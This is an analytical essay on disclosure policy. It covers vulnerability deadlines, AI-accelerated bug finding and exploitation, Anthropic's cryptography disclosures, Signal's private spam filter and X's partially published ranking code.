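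Google Project Zero's public list shows that some flaws take months to fix. By 3 November 2026, the team had recorded fixes for 57 flaws on that year's list. Vendors had taken between 0 and 101 days to fix them, but for 46 of the flaws the team did not know when the fix first reached a user's device. Six more reports had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of these concerned Google's own Android system or Pixel phones, and two of the six had been open for 231 days.

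### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

By July 2025, Google Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws. Vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time, and the team had published the other 95 without a patch. The team also says that one vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates.

These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadlines. Vendors may also treat a report from Google differently from one sent by a stranger. The team acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that came without a deadline, so some of the speed may have come from delaying other fixes.

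In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly 2.5 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a 1% chance of finishing a patch each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

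### What disclosure does to attacks

Full disclosure also speeds up attackers. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed first to vendors or security companies. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch for suspicious traffic, at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary, and Mitra and Ransbotham matched them to descriptions of each flaw in a US government database.

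After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks also ended sooner. In the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest this is because publicity also makes defenders act sooner, and attackers move on once an attack stops working. They don't conclude that telling vendors first is better. A firm that patches within days may gain from full disclosure, while one that patches every few months is exposed for longer.

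Researchers had chosen how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups may have differed in ways the database did not record. The study also counted attacks without measuring their damage, and an attack made before a patch exists may do more damage than a later one.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when researchers were reporting many other flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose these periods, when security staff are busiest.

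### How often two people find the same flaw

The case for a deadline depends heavily on whether somebody else will find the flaw. A vendor can take two years to fix a flaw without any user being harmed if nobody else finds it, but even 90 days is too long if attackers will find it next week.

Two studies from 2017 seem to point in opposite directions on how safe it is to keep a flaw secret. The research organisation RAND examined flaws that their finders had kept private. According to the security company Flashpoint, an average of 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure, which makes secrecy look fairly safe. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead found that a second person had discovered 12.7% of the flaws in its data, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The figure was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For both products,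 more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

The two results are compatible. Many people look for flaws in Chrome and Android and report them for a reward, so they sometimes find the same ones. RAND's flaws came from a private collection, and a flaw that someone else quickly found and reported would not have stayed in it for long. A vendor cannot tell whether others will soon find a given flaw. Counts of duplicate reports leave out attackers, who don't file reports, so the real rate of rediscovery is probably higher than 12.7%.

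### More reports and faster exploits

AI has made flaws much cheaper to find. Niels Provos, a security engineer writing for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes a system that uses commercial AI models to search a moderately sized program for $30 to $150. With an open-weight model, the system found an eighteen-year-old flaw in a widely used library. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can run a similar search on the same code, so the rediscovery rates from 2017 are likely too low for 2026.

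Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that language models now find so many bugs that people struggle to sort, check and fix them all. Provos thinks false alarms are a large part of the problem, so his system tries to produce a working demonstration of each flaw before anyone reports it. Real flaws also take time to fix. Project Zero lists 14 reports that it sent to Apple on 25 August 2026 alone, and Apple had fixed four of the flaws by 3 November. Apple has a large security staff, while many open-source projects are maintained by volunteers in their spare time. If Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about busy periods still holds, a permanent backlog would give attackers a lasting advantage.

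AI also helps attackers learn from patches. A patch shows which lines of code the developer changed, and a skilled person can work backwards from them to the flaw. This used to take hours, which gave users some time to update. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the training company PentesterLab, argues that language models have removed most of that delay. He gives two examples from July 2026, a flaw in the Java library Fastjson and one in the publishing software WordPress. In both cases, other people built working exploits before the original researchers published their full accounts.

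Project Zero's 30-day wait after a patch therefore protects users less than it used to. The team defends the wait mainly as an incentive for vendors to release patches early and get users to install them. It never relied on the wait much for secrecy, since it has long held that attackers quickly work out what a patch fixes.

AI does more to weaken Project Zero's argument that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers. The team reasons that it usually publishes only one part of an attack, that the remaining work takes a lot of effort, and that anyone able to do that work could find another flaw anyway. An attacker who can give the remaining work to an AI model may no longer need the skill to do it themselves.

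The trial of early notices also looks riskier than it did in July 2025. Willis assumed that attackers learn almost nothing from knowing that a flaw exists, since all complex software has flaws. Nyffenegger says that in the Fastjson case, a public mention was enough to make other people start looking for the flaw. Project Zero's notices are vaguer than most announcements of this kind (the entries for Apple often list only "Image Codecs"), but a narrower product name would give an attacker with an AI model a good place to start.

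### Exploitarium

On 27 June 2026 a researcher using the name "bikini" published about 15 working exploits for flaws in open-source software without telling its maintainers. The collection, called Exploitarium, grew to more than 30 exploits within days. It covered the Linux kernel, the video player VLC, the compression program 7-Zip and many other projects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Behind 'Exploitarium' Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*.

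The researcher had used an OpenAI model to automate fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program random or malformed input until it fails. The model was not among the most capable, and bikini said a better one helps only marginally if a person supervises the work well. The researcher checked the results and wrote the exploits by hand.

Bikini had followed the usual procedure before, but this time wanted to attract people to the field, and argued that a flaw that still works is more interesting to study than one that requires installing outdated software. Bikini also argued that publication speeds up patching and so limits attackers who may already know about the flaws. Asked whether a warning against misuse would stop criminals, bikini said that of course it would not.

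The most serious flaw was in libssh2, a library that programs use to make secure connections to other computers. It let an attacker run code without logging in and scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. A security analyst told the magazine that attackers were already using it. The maintainers had added a fix to their development code but had not yet included it in a release.

Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same flaw to the security company VulnCheck, which published it through the normal process. This supports bikini's point that other people may already know about a flaw, but it also weakens the case for publishing without notice, because coordinated disclosure handled the flaw.

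Exploitarium did help some defenders. Ethan Andrews, the analyst who reported the attacks, wrote and released 44 detection rules for the published exploits. Twelve more of the flaws received CVE numbers, while other researchers dismissed some of the rest as trivial. But the maintainers could have received the same information privately and written patches before attackers saw it. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck expects more releases like this one. A deadline restrains only researchers who choose to follow it, and cheap AI tools let more people find flaws without learning the profession's customs.

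### Whether to disguise a fix

Maintainers of open-source software publish every change they make, so a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Nyffenegger suggests that they may have to disguise some of their fixes. He compares this to the Second World War, when the British sent out reconnaissance planes so that the Germans would have another explanation for attacks made possible by codebreaking.

For years, some developers have buried security fixes among thousands of lines of unrelated changes, and critics long accused the Linux kernel's developers of fixing security flaws without saying so. Nyffenegger thinks that burying a fix no longer works, because a language model can read through all the changes. He suggests that maintainers could present a fix as an optimisation or routine tidying of the code. They could also make the revealing changes before the security release, or remove something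 that many attacks depend on, which reveals less about any particular flaw. He isn't sure that open-source projects can use these methods without losing the transparency they depend on.

Project Zero's argument against hiding technical details also applies to disguised fixes. Attackers have a strong incentive to study patches and will learn what they need anyway. Most defenders can't study every patch, so they depend on others to tell them which ones matter. A disguised fix may therefore mainly mislead administrators who install security updates the same day but postpone routine ones.

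A false explanation also seems unlikely to hide a fix's purpose for long, because a language model can compare how the old and new versions of the program behave. Disguising fixes would make it harder for volunteers to spot a malicious contributor, who would be disguising changes too. Removing something that many attacks depend on has neither drawback, and is often good engineering anyway.

### Two disclosures about cryptography

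A flaw in a cryptographic algorithm is harder to fix than a bug, because everyone who uses the algorithm may have to replace it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed such flaws in two very different ways.

The first was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK for standards designed to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

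Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and companies. On 28 July it published the full method with demonstration code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers helped to verify the attack. They then withdrew HAWK from the competition. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, described this as good news, because NIST publishes candidates so that people can find their flaws before anyone relies on them. Nobody was using HAWK, so publication put no users at risk. Anthropic noted that researchers would need a different plan if a model found a practical attack on a system in use.

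On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses, or exactly when.

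The announcements caused a lot of confusion. One US notice reported no immediate and widespread threat, while another, from the National Security Agency alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Anthropic had also just published papers about the kind of mathematics behind the new standards, so it had to be explained in the joint statement that those papers were unrelated to the discoveries. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that people speculated in the absence of fuller information, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

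The companies had a reasonable case for secrecy. The remedy is to move to the new standards, which takes large organisations years. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish their own move until the first half of 2027. CERT/CC also allows more time when a fix requires a change to a standard. Naming the algorithm would show other laboratories where to look, and the companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

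The same acknowledgement is also a reason not to delay publication too long. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third may do so soon. Until publication, an organisation that can't replace all its cryptography at once doesn't know what to replace first, and outside cryptographers can't check whether the threat is as distant as the companies say.

Google faced a similar problem in 2017, after working with a Dutch research institute to break SHA-1, an old algorithm for producing digital fingerprints of files. They named the algorithm and published two different files with the same fingerprint to prove that the attack worked, but held back the code for 90 days. Cryptographers had already been warning against SHA-1 for more than a decade, so naming it gave attackers little new information. Anthropic and OpenAI may be protecting something that attackers don't yet suspect,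 but they have set no date for publishing the rest.

### Where the precedent fits a partial release

Coordinated disclosure works well for a safety system when somebody can fix the weakness being kept private. Suppose a tester finds that a company's content classifier misses threats written in a particular dialect. She can tell the company privately, give it 90 days to retrain the classifier, and then publish her finding. By then the finding is of little use against that classifier, and other companies can check their own for the same problem.

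Delayed publication works badly for the rules of a detector, because no patch makes them safe to publish. Knowing a spam filter's limit on messages to strangers helps spammers for as long as the filter uses that limit. A 90-day deadline would force the operator to invent a new rule every three months or let spammers read the current one. The operator could publish rules it no longer uses, but only if the new ones are different enough that the old ones don't reveal them.

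Deadlines also depend on an outsider who knows the secret. Project Zero can publish a flaw in Apple's software whether or not Apple agrees, so Apple has a reason to fix it quickly. When a company withholds its own detection rules, no outsider has a copy, so no outsider can set a deadline. The company may have good reasons for secrecy at first, but it will face little pressure to notice when those reasons no longer apply.

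## Signal's open server and private spam filter

Signal withholds its spam-detection code indefinitely but publishes nearly everything around it, so outsiders can check much of what the secret code can do. In Signal's post of 1 November 2021, jimio wrote that the interfaces to the spam code would be public while the implementation behind them would stay private. Signal promised to keep the private code as small as it could.

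Signal's encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which means it is designed to stay secure even if attackers know everything except the keys. But spam detection, in jimio's words, is "an ongoing chore for which there is no concrete resolution", and spammers would adapt faster if they could read each of Signal's countermeasures.

This is a good reason to hide rules and thresholds, but a weaker reason to hide the whole implementation. Matrix, an open messaging network, has a filtering server with public source code, *policyserv* (2026), which lets each community apply its own filters and moderation policies. Signal doesn't explain in its post why it couldn't also publish an engine and keep only the settings private. Perhaps a filter that can't read messages measures so few things that spammers could learn most of what they need from the engine alone. Like Signal, Bitsocial keeps the filter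 itself private, publishing the packages that connect online communities to its spam blocker but not the server that scores their posts.

### Catching spammers without reading messages

Most online services look for spam by reading messages or by studying who talks to whom. Signal designed its system so that it can't read messages or see users' contact lists. It therefore relies on its apps to make spam less effective, on recipients to report it, and on its server to monitor how accounts behave.

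A first message from someone outside the recipient's address book arrives as a request. The app blurs the sender's photo until the recipient taps it, because scammers had been using provocative pictures. It also doesn't turn web addresses into links. The recipient can accept the request, delete it, block the sender, or block and report them.

In 2021, a spam report contained only the phone number that had started the conversation and a one-time anonymous message ID. The desktop app's public code shows two later changes. Signal's *Update message reporting to use sender ACI instead of E164* replaced the phone number with an account identifier. Signal's *Support reporting token on envelope* then added a token, which the server attaches to a message and the app returns if the user reports the sender. The app doesn't interpret the token, so its code doesn't reveal what the token contains. One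 guess is that it describes the circumstances in which the server accepted the message, which would save Signal from keeping such records about everybody.

Signal can challenge an account that people repeatedly report, that seems to be automated, or that makes too many requests. The account can't send more messages until it passes. *Implement 428 response with a captcha* (De Smet, 2022) records a case involving Whisperfish, an unofficial Signal app. When somebody with a new account tried to send a message, the server refused and offered two ways to continue. One was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for a program to solve. The other was a push challenge, in which the server sends a code through the phone's notification system and the app sends it back. The refusal also included a retry delay of 86,400 seconds, or one day.

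### What outsiders can see of the filter

Signal's public server repository contains an entry called "spam-filter", which points to a separate module that Signal doesn't publish. A short version identifier, such as d9852e294a, appears beside the name. The identifier changes when Signal installs a new version, so outsiders can tell when the filter was updated but not what changed.

The private code was already in place when Signal announced it. On the day of the post, Signal updated the module, then called "abusive-message-filter" (Signal, 2021). Updates can come within days of each other. Signal installed new versions on 1, 4 and 17 April 2024 (Signal, 2024), and was still updating the filter in late June 2025 (Signal, 2025).

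The public code also shows where the server calls the filter, and the list has grown. Signal (2022) extended filtering to account creation. Signal (2023) let the filter set the CAPTCHA score that a challenged user must reach. Signal (2024) had the spam check supply the report token, which had previously needed a separate call. The filter does more than it did in 2021, and jimio expected its size to grow with its abilities. But outsiders can't count its lines of code, so they can't tell whether Signal has kept its promise to keep the private part small.

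During phone-number verification, Signal's private spam-filtering code used to run as a request filter, which examines a request before the server's ordinary code handles it. In February 2024, Signal replaced this with explicit calls that pass on the same information (Signal, 2024). Readers of the public code can now see what the server passes to the private code at that step.

The public interface documents the data the filter is meant to receive, but it can't stop a filter written to collect more from doing so. Signal keeps the module in the server's own source tree, which suggests that it runs as part of the same program, and code inside a program can often access more data than its interface provides.

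### The missing year and the backdoor suspicion

Signal's users had a recent reason to doubt its openness when it announced the private filter. It had published no updates to its public server code for almost a year after April 2020. According to Android Police's *It looks like Signal isn't as open source as you thought* (2021), people filled the repository with complaints, and the German publication Golem asked for an explanation but got none. Android Police worried less about message security than about people who wanted to run their own servers but had only old code to start from.

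In early April 2021, Signal released server versions 3.21 through 5.48 all at once. Each change carried the date Signal had made it privately. *Signal Just Made One Years Worth Of Server-Side Source Code Available* (Lin, 2021) pointed out that anyone who glanced at the history afterwards would think Signal had been publishing all along.

Moxie Marlinspike, then Signal's chief executive, apologised in a comment that XDA Developers' *Signal updates public server code* (2021) printed in full. He blamed several overlapping releases and a large increase in spam, which had made Signal reluctant to show spammers its countermeasures right away. He denied that Signal was under a gag order and promised to publish changes sooner. Seven months later, Signal permanently removed the spam code from public view.

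Announcing that some code is withheld is better than leaving an unexplained gap, because people then know what is missing. But outsiders noticed the gap only because the public copy had stopped changing. They would have missed it if Signal had kept publishing plausible code while running something else.

The open-source advocate Doug Belshaw voiced the resulting suspicion in a post titled *Is this a Signal backdoor?* Belshaw wasn't sure ("Maybe this is nothing. Maybe it's something"), but thought people were entitled to wonder about government access, since plenty of open-source software already filters spam in email and comments. Signal's filter, unlike most of those, can't read the text it judges, which weakens the comparison. But the suspicion doesn't depend on the comparison. A company under secret orders would also say that it was only fighting spam, and outsiders can't rule this out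 by inspecting the filter because its code is private.

### What a malicious filter could do

Signal's answer is that users never had to trust the server. The sender's phone encrypts each message and the recipient's phone decrypts it, while the server passes along data it can't read. The spam filter is part of the server, so whatever the apps protect from a completely malicious server, they also protect from a malicious filter, whether or not anyone has inspected it. Marlinspike had made the same argument about the missing year, saying that no "malware" Signal could install on the server would matter.

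Under this argument, users have to trust only the apps, which they can check through reproducible builds. Else (2021) drew the same contrast between apps and servers when discussing Telegram, a rival service that keeps all its server code private, partly on the ground that nobody could verify it anyway. That reasoning is much less reassuring for Telegram. A secret component is safe only to the extent that something public limits the harm it can do, and Telegram's servers can read ordinary chats, which aren't encrypted end to end.

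For Signal, the limits are strong in some places and absent in others.

| What users expect | If the private filter were malicious |
|---|---|
| Nobody else can read messages | Still holds, if the app has the right key for each contact |
| Strangers' profile names and photos stay hidden from Signal | Still holds, because the apps encrypt them too |
| The app has the right key for each contact | Holds only if someone checks the keys |
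| Signal doesn't record who talks to whom, when and from where | Fails |
| Messages arrive | Fails, although senders may notice |
| Signal treats accounts fairly | Fails, and users would struggle to prove it |

The weak point in Signal's encryption is that apps rely on the server for each person's key, so a malicious server could supply a false key, then intercept and read messages. Two users can detect this by comparing a safety number that the app displays, but many people never do. Key transparency automates the check with a public log of keys that outsiders can audit. Exceeds AI, which generates summaries of programmers' work, describes one developer adding support for several auditors to Signal's server in May 2025. Keeping the spam filter secret makes this attack no easier, because an operator willing to attack its users could do so from any part of the server.

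Metadata, the record of who communicates with whom and when, has less protection. A server needs each message's destination to deliver it, and it receives the internet address of each device that connects. Signal can choose not to keep this information, but the apps can't stop Signal from keeping it. SecurityWeek's *Signal Working on Improving Anti-Spam Capabilities* links to an earlier story reporting that Signal answered a grand jury subpoena with only two timestamps. That is good evidence of how little Signal had stored at the time. The private filter could later start recording more, and outsiders would see only a new version identifier.

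Publishing the filter would help catch mistakes, though it wouldn't stop a dishonest operator. If a Signal engineer accidentally wrote code that logged every recipient of a suspicious account's messages, an outside reader might spot it in a public filter, but only Signal's staff can spot it in a private one. The untrusted-server argument doesn't address this loss of outside review, since it covers only the data that the apps keep from the server.

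### Honest users who meet the filter

Unfair treatment can also happen without malice. Healthchecks.io, a service that alerts people when their automated tasks fail, found that it could not send Signal messages to new recipients. According to its notice, *Some messages to Signal users failing*, staff had previously lifted the block by solving a CAPTCHA, but that stopped working. They later found that Signal limits both the sending account and the internet address it uses. They had been hitting the limit on one server and submitting the CAPTCHA solution from another.

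Ordinary users have had less success. In the forum thread *Signal and hCaptcha*, a person whose app kept demanding CAPTCHAs got several possible explanations, including a privacy setting, a flagged internet address and a spammer in a group chat. The demands stopped after the user deleted two undelivered test messages to one contact. Another participant had asked Signal for help and heard nothing more after describing the problem. The thread shows how hard it is to contest a decision without knowing the rule behind it. It doesn't show that the filter makes many mistakes, because people who have no trouble with it have little reason to post.

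Publishing every rule would help both these users and spammers. Signal could instead tell a challenged user which broad category of behaviour caused the challenge, or publish how many challenges go to people who then pass. Either would reveal much less than the full rules, and neither would reveal a threshold. Outsiders could also test for some kinds of unfairness without seeing the filter's code, for example by opening similar accounts in different countries and comparing how often Signal challenges them.

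### Whether secrecy reduced spam

Signal's announcement gives no spam figures from before or after the change, and the repository records only that updates happened, so neither shows that secrecy reduced spam. Three updates in 17 days could mean that Signal was staying ahead of spammers, or that spammers were getting past each version of the filter without having the code.

A fall in spam after 2021 wouldn't show that keeping the filter private helped, because Signal described several other changes in the same post. Blurred photos, inactive links and the report button might all have reduced spam even with a public filter. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require a separate comparison between private and public filters.

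Signal may already have the data to test whether keeping anti-spam code private helps stop spam. Marlinspike's explanation implies that the code released in April 2021 included anti-spam measures that Signal had kept private for months. If so, spammers could read them after the release, and Signal could check whether more spam got past those measures in the following weeks than in the weeks before. A sharp rise would suggest that secrecy had been working, though Signal would have to allow for the fact that spam was already increasing.

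An experiment would be more convincing. Signal could take pairs of rules that catch about the same amount of spam, publish one of each pair at random, and measure how quickly the published and unpublished rules lose their effect. To measure this, staff could take a random sample of accounts that had recently contacted strangers and judge from reports and behaviour whether each was sending spam, without knowing which rules had applied to it. The number of user reports would be a worse measure, because it also rises when more people discover the report button.

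The Healthchecks.io case suggests that the difference might be smaller than Signal assumes. A legitimate company with no interest in defeating the filter worked out one of its rules from error messages alone, and spammers have more accounts to lose and more reason to experiment. Secrecy probably still slows them down, though only Signal has the data to measure by how much. Because Signal can update the filter several times a month, even a short delay may matter.

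## X's recommendation code and the parts left out

Signal's apps limit the harm its private filter can do, because they encrypt messages before the server receives them. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much more of the code that ranks and filters its posts, but nothing in the published code limits what the unpublished code can do. X's "For You" feed combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't. The feed's code is partly a safety system, since it includes classifiers that look for spam and abuse, and filters that hide or demote what the classifiers find.

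### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to X's list of contents, the repository includes services that collect candidate posts, a neural network that ranks them, a model that rates each account's reputation, models that detect sexual or abusive content, and filters that remove or demote posts.

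Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twitter's system predicted how likely a user was to take actions such as liking a post, replying to it or asking to see fewer like it. It multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results, and posts with higher totals appeared higher in the feed. Twitter published the code for training the prediction models but withheld the trained models and the records of user behaviour behind them. Narayanan says it couldn't release these without violating users' privacy. Without them, outsiders couldn't run the system to find out why a particular post reached a particular person, or which kinds of content the system tended to amplify.

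Twitter suggested training the models on simulated data. Narayanan thought this would help engineers learning to build such a system, but not people who study how information spreads, because a model learns what to recommend from real users' behaviour. Models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

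For most kinds of violation, Twitter withheld even the training code for its trust and safety classifiers, which detect posts that break its rules. It worried that people would use the code to game the system. Narayanan considered the missing code a significant omission. Platforms increasingly demote borderline posts quietly instead of removing them, so the missing classifiers affect many posts without their authors knowing.

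Narayanan considered the weights the most important disclosure, because no major platform had published them before. They showed that marking a post "not interested" has a large effect, so users can improve their feeds with a little effort. Twitter adjusted the weights often and stored them outside the code, so it had to publish them separately. The public copy would stay useful only while Twitter kept it up to date.

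Even when the code includes a number, readers may learn little about its effect. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the posts' reach might grow less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the actual increase, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

### What X published in 2026

PPC Land reported that on 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days, and again every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X released the code on 20 January. Its description, which the GitHub user uk0 copied under the title *X For You Feed Algorithm*, lists four components. Thunder stores recent posts, Phoenix finds and ranks posts with a model based on Musk's chatbot Grok, Home Mixer assembles the feed, and Candidate Pipeline is a general framework for building such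 systems. The description includes the scoring formula but not its weights. It also mentions a filter for spam, violence and gore, but X added the service that classifies posts only in May.

X left the weights out of its published recommendation code "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), although Twitter had published an earlier set in 2023. X also left out the trained model. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

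| Part left out | Release | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code for most abuse classifiers | 2023 | People could use it to game the system | Safety |
| Trained models and user data | 2023 | Privacy, according to Narayanan | Privacy |
| Engagement weights | January 2026 | "Security reasons" | Safety |
| Production model and training data | January 2026 | None in X's description of the code | Probably privacy and commerce |
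| Instructions for the spam classifier | August 2026 | To make the system harder to game | Safety |

None of these stated reasons is commercial, though X surely has commercial reasons too, since a rival with the trained model could copy much of the feed. Messing pointed out in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023) that technology companies very rarely open up a product so central to how they make money.

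X promised to update the code every four weeks after the January release but missed the first four due dates: 17 February, 17 March, 14 April and 12 May. BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* found that the repository still contained only the original upload. The first update came on 15 May, 115 days after the release, and the next major one on 13 August, 90 days later. xAI, the Musk company that hosts the code, lists another update on 10 September, four weeks after the August one.

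The 2023 code had also become outdated. Most of its files dated from the first upload, though Gizmodo found that a few had changed as late as 2025. Social Media Today's report that the company never updated the code is therefore slightly overstated.

The May update added a small trained model that anyone could run, along with classifiers for spam and rule-breaking posts. But Roberg found in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the main code could not be built because it referred to more than sixty settings in a file that X had not published. These settings included the weights for likes and reports.

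X published those weights in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, says the release also included the visibility filters and the production code for training and running the ranking model, with artificial data for trying it out. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234. Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X added a comment explaining that each weight applies to the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like.

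X also explained that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. If people share a link to a post in a group chat and all report it, their reports shouldn't have the same effect. This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, so the security case for hiding the weights in January seems weaker, unless X changed the system in the meantime.

### Why the same amount of code can reveal less

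In its January description, X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. Twitter's 2023 ranker already used a neural network to predict engagement, so Lazzaroni overstates the change by describing it as a move from counting real likes and shares to predicting them. The bigger change was to the network's inputs. X used to give it many measurements that engineers had designed, and readers of the code could see what those were. The new model learns what matters in a user's history.

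Readers of X's published code can see what the remaining hand-written rules do, but not what the model has learned. One rule, for example, multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. A rule that demoted posts about a political party would be just as visible. But if the model demoted those posts because it had learned to expect more reports on them, the published code would be no different.

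Under X's August weights, a lot can depend on the model. In an example with invented probabilities, two versions of the model both predict a 10% chance that a viewer will like a post and a 2% chance that the viewer will reply, but they predict different chances that the viewer will report it.

| Predicted action | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Like (weight 0.5) | 10% → 0.050 | 10% → 0.050 |
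| Reply (weight 5) | 2% → 0.100 | 2% → 0.100 |
| Report (weight −234) | 0.01% → −0.023 | 0.05% → −0.117 |
| Score | 0.127 | 0.033 |

Version B gives the post about a quarter of the score, but the published code and weights are the same in both cases. Readers can't tell from the small model from May which of the two versions X runs, because the production model is larger and may have learned different things.

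For this reason, Gregor Wiedemann judged the 2026 code less transparent than it first appears in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research. He says earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that even X's engineers can no longer see or understand many of the decisions, because the network makes them.

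### The spam rules X did publish

Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *Excluded to reduce gameability*, based on a reading of the August code, describes how X handles coordinated spam in replies. A language model reads a thread and suggests which replies are spam. Fixed checks then confirm or reject each suggestion. For example, X rejects a suggestion if the person who started the thread has already answered the account that posted the reply. If the checks confirm the suggestion, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that can limit who sees it.

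X withheld the language model's instructions, explaining in a code note that this was to "reduce gameability". But it published the rules for when the check runs. X skips threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international organisations.

A spammer may find these exemptions more useful than the instructions, since they show where this check never runs. The damage is probably limited, because few people read replies to small accounts and a high reputation is hard to get. X could measure the damage by comparing spam replies to accounts just below and just above 1,000 followers, before and after 13 August.

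The same lines are also the best argument for the release. They show that X exempts governments and leaves small accounts without this protection, and outsiders can now object to these policy decisions, which X had not mentioned in its announcement. *What's missing*, an unsigned list of gaps in the August code, reports that X withheld other numbers and that several severity cutoffs for violations appear only as the placeholder 9.99.

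### Trust that the published code can't justify

X says it wants to let people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to Social Media Today. In January, Musk made a more modest argument. He called the algorithm "dumb" but wrote that people could at least watch X struggle to improve it, which no other social media company allowed. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, wants outsiders to audit and criticise the ranking code, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*. In August, X also began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility. This gives users information about their own accounts that general code can't provide. But an empty summary doesn't prove equal treatment, because X can demote some accounts without labelling them, as Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled* explains.

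Thickstun objects that the releases are "redacted" and give "a pretense" of transparency. He says they give the impression that somebody could use the code to audit or oversee the platform, which he thinks isn't possible at all. He was speaking before the August release, which would let an auditor check far more of the rules, though still not the production model.

His objection applies to partial releases in general. A publisher chooses which parts to show, and those parts may lead people to trust the ones it withholds. If a fair platform and a biased one could both publish the same code, that code is no evidence that a platform is fair. Reading it can still reveal bugs and bad rules, but the absence of bad rules in the published part is weak evidence about a system that makes most of its decisions in the unpublished parts.

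People read too much into X's code. Engadget describes a thread on how to go viral, viewed more than 350,000 times, that drew conclusions Thickstun says nobody could draw from the release. The 468-likes claim was a similar mistake. There is less evidence that the releases made people trust X more. Many public reactions were hostile. Within two days of the first release, *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) reported critics' complaints about the missing data. In 2026, crypto users accused X of "open-washing". People who hear that X is open source but never look at the code may be most at risk of false assurance.

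### What an auditor would need

An outside auditor needs the production model, the current weights and rules, and realistic user histories to test how the feed behaves. The auditor could then write pairs of posts that differ only in the party they praise, score both posts for the same viewers, and check whether posts praising one party consistently score higher. The same test could be repeated for language, topic or the author's subscription.

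The auditor must also know that X uses the model it handed over. Volunteers could record the feeds on their phones and share their histories with the auditor. If the model can't reproduce those feeds when given the same candidate posts, X has supplied the wrong model or left out something important. To find out how the feed changes people's behaviour, the auditor would also need X to run randomised experiments or share the results of its own, because users react to what they see and the model learns from their reactions.

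X could provide all of this without publishing any of it, for example by letting auditors work on X's computers and take away only their results. Privacy, commercial secrecy and the risk of people gaming the system are good reasons to keep a model off GitHub, but much weaker reasons to refuse an auditor bound to confidentiality. The public would have to trust the auditors, so X shouldn't be the only one to choose them. The auditors would also have to repeat their tests whenever X retrained the model.

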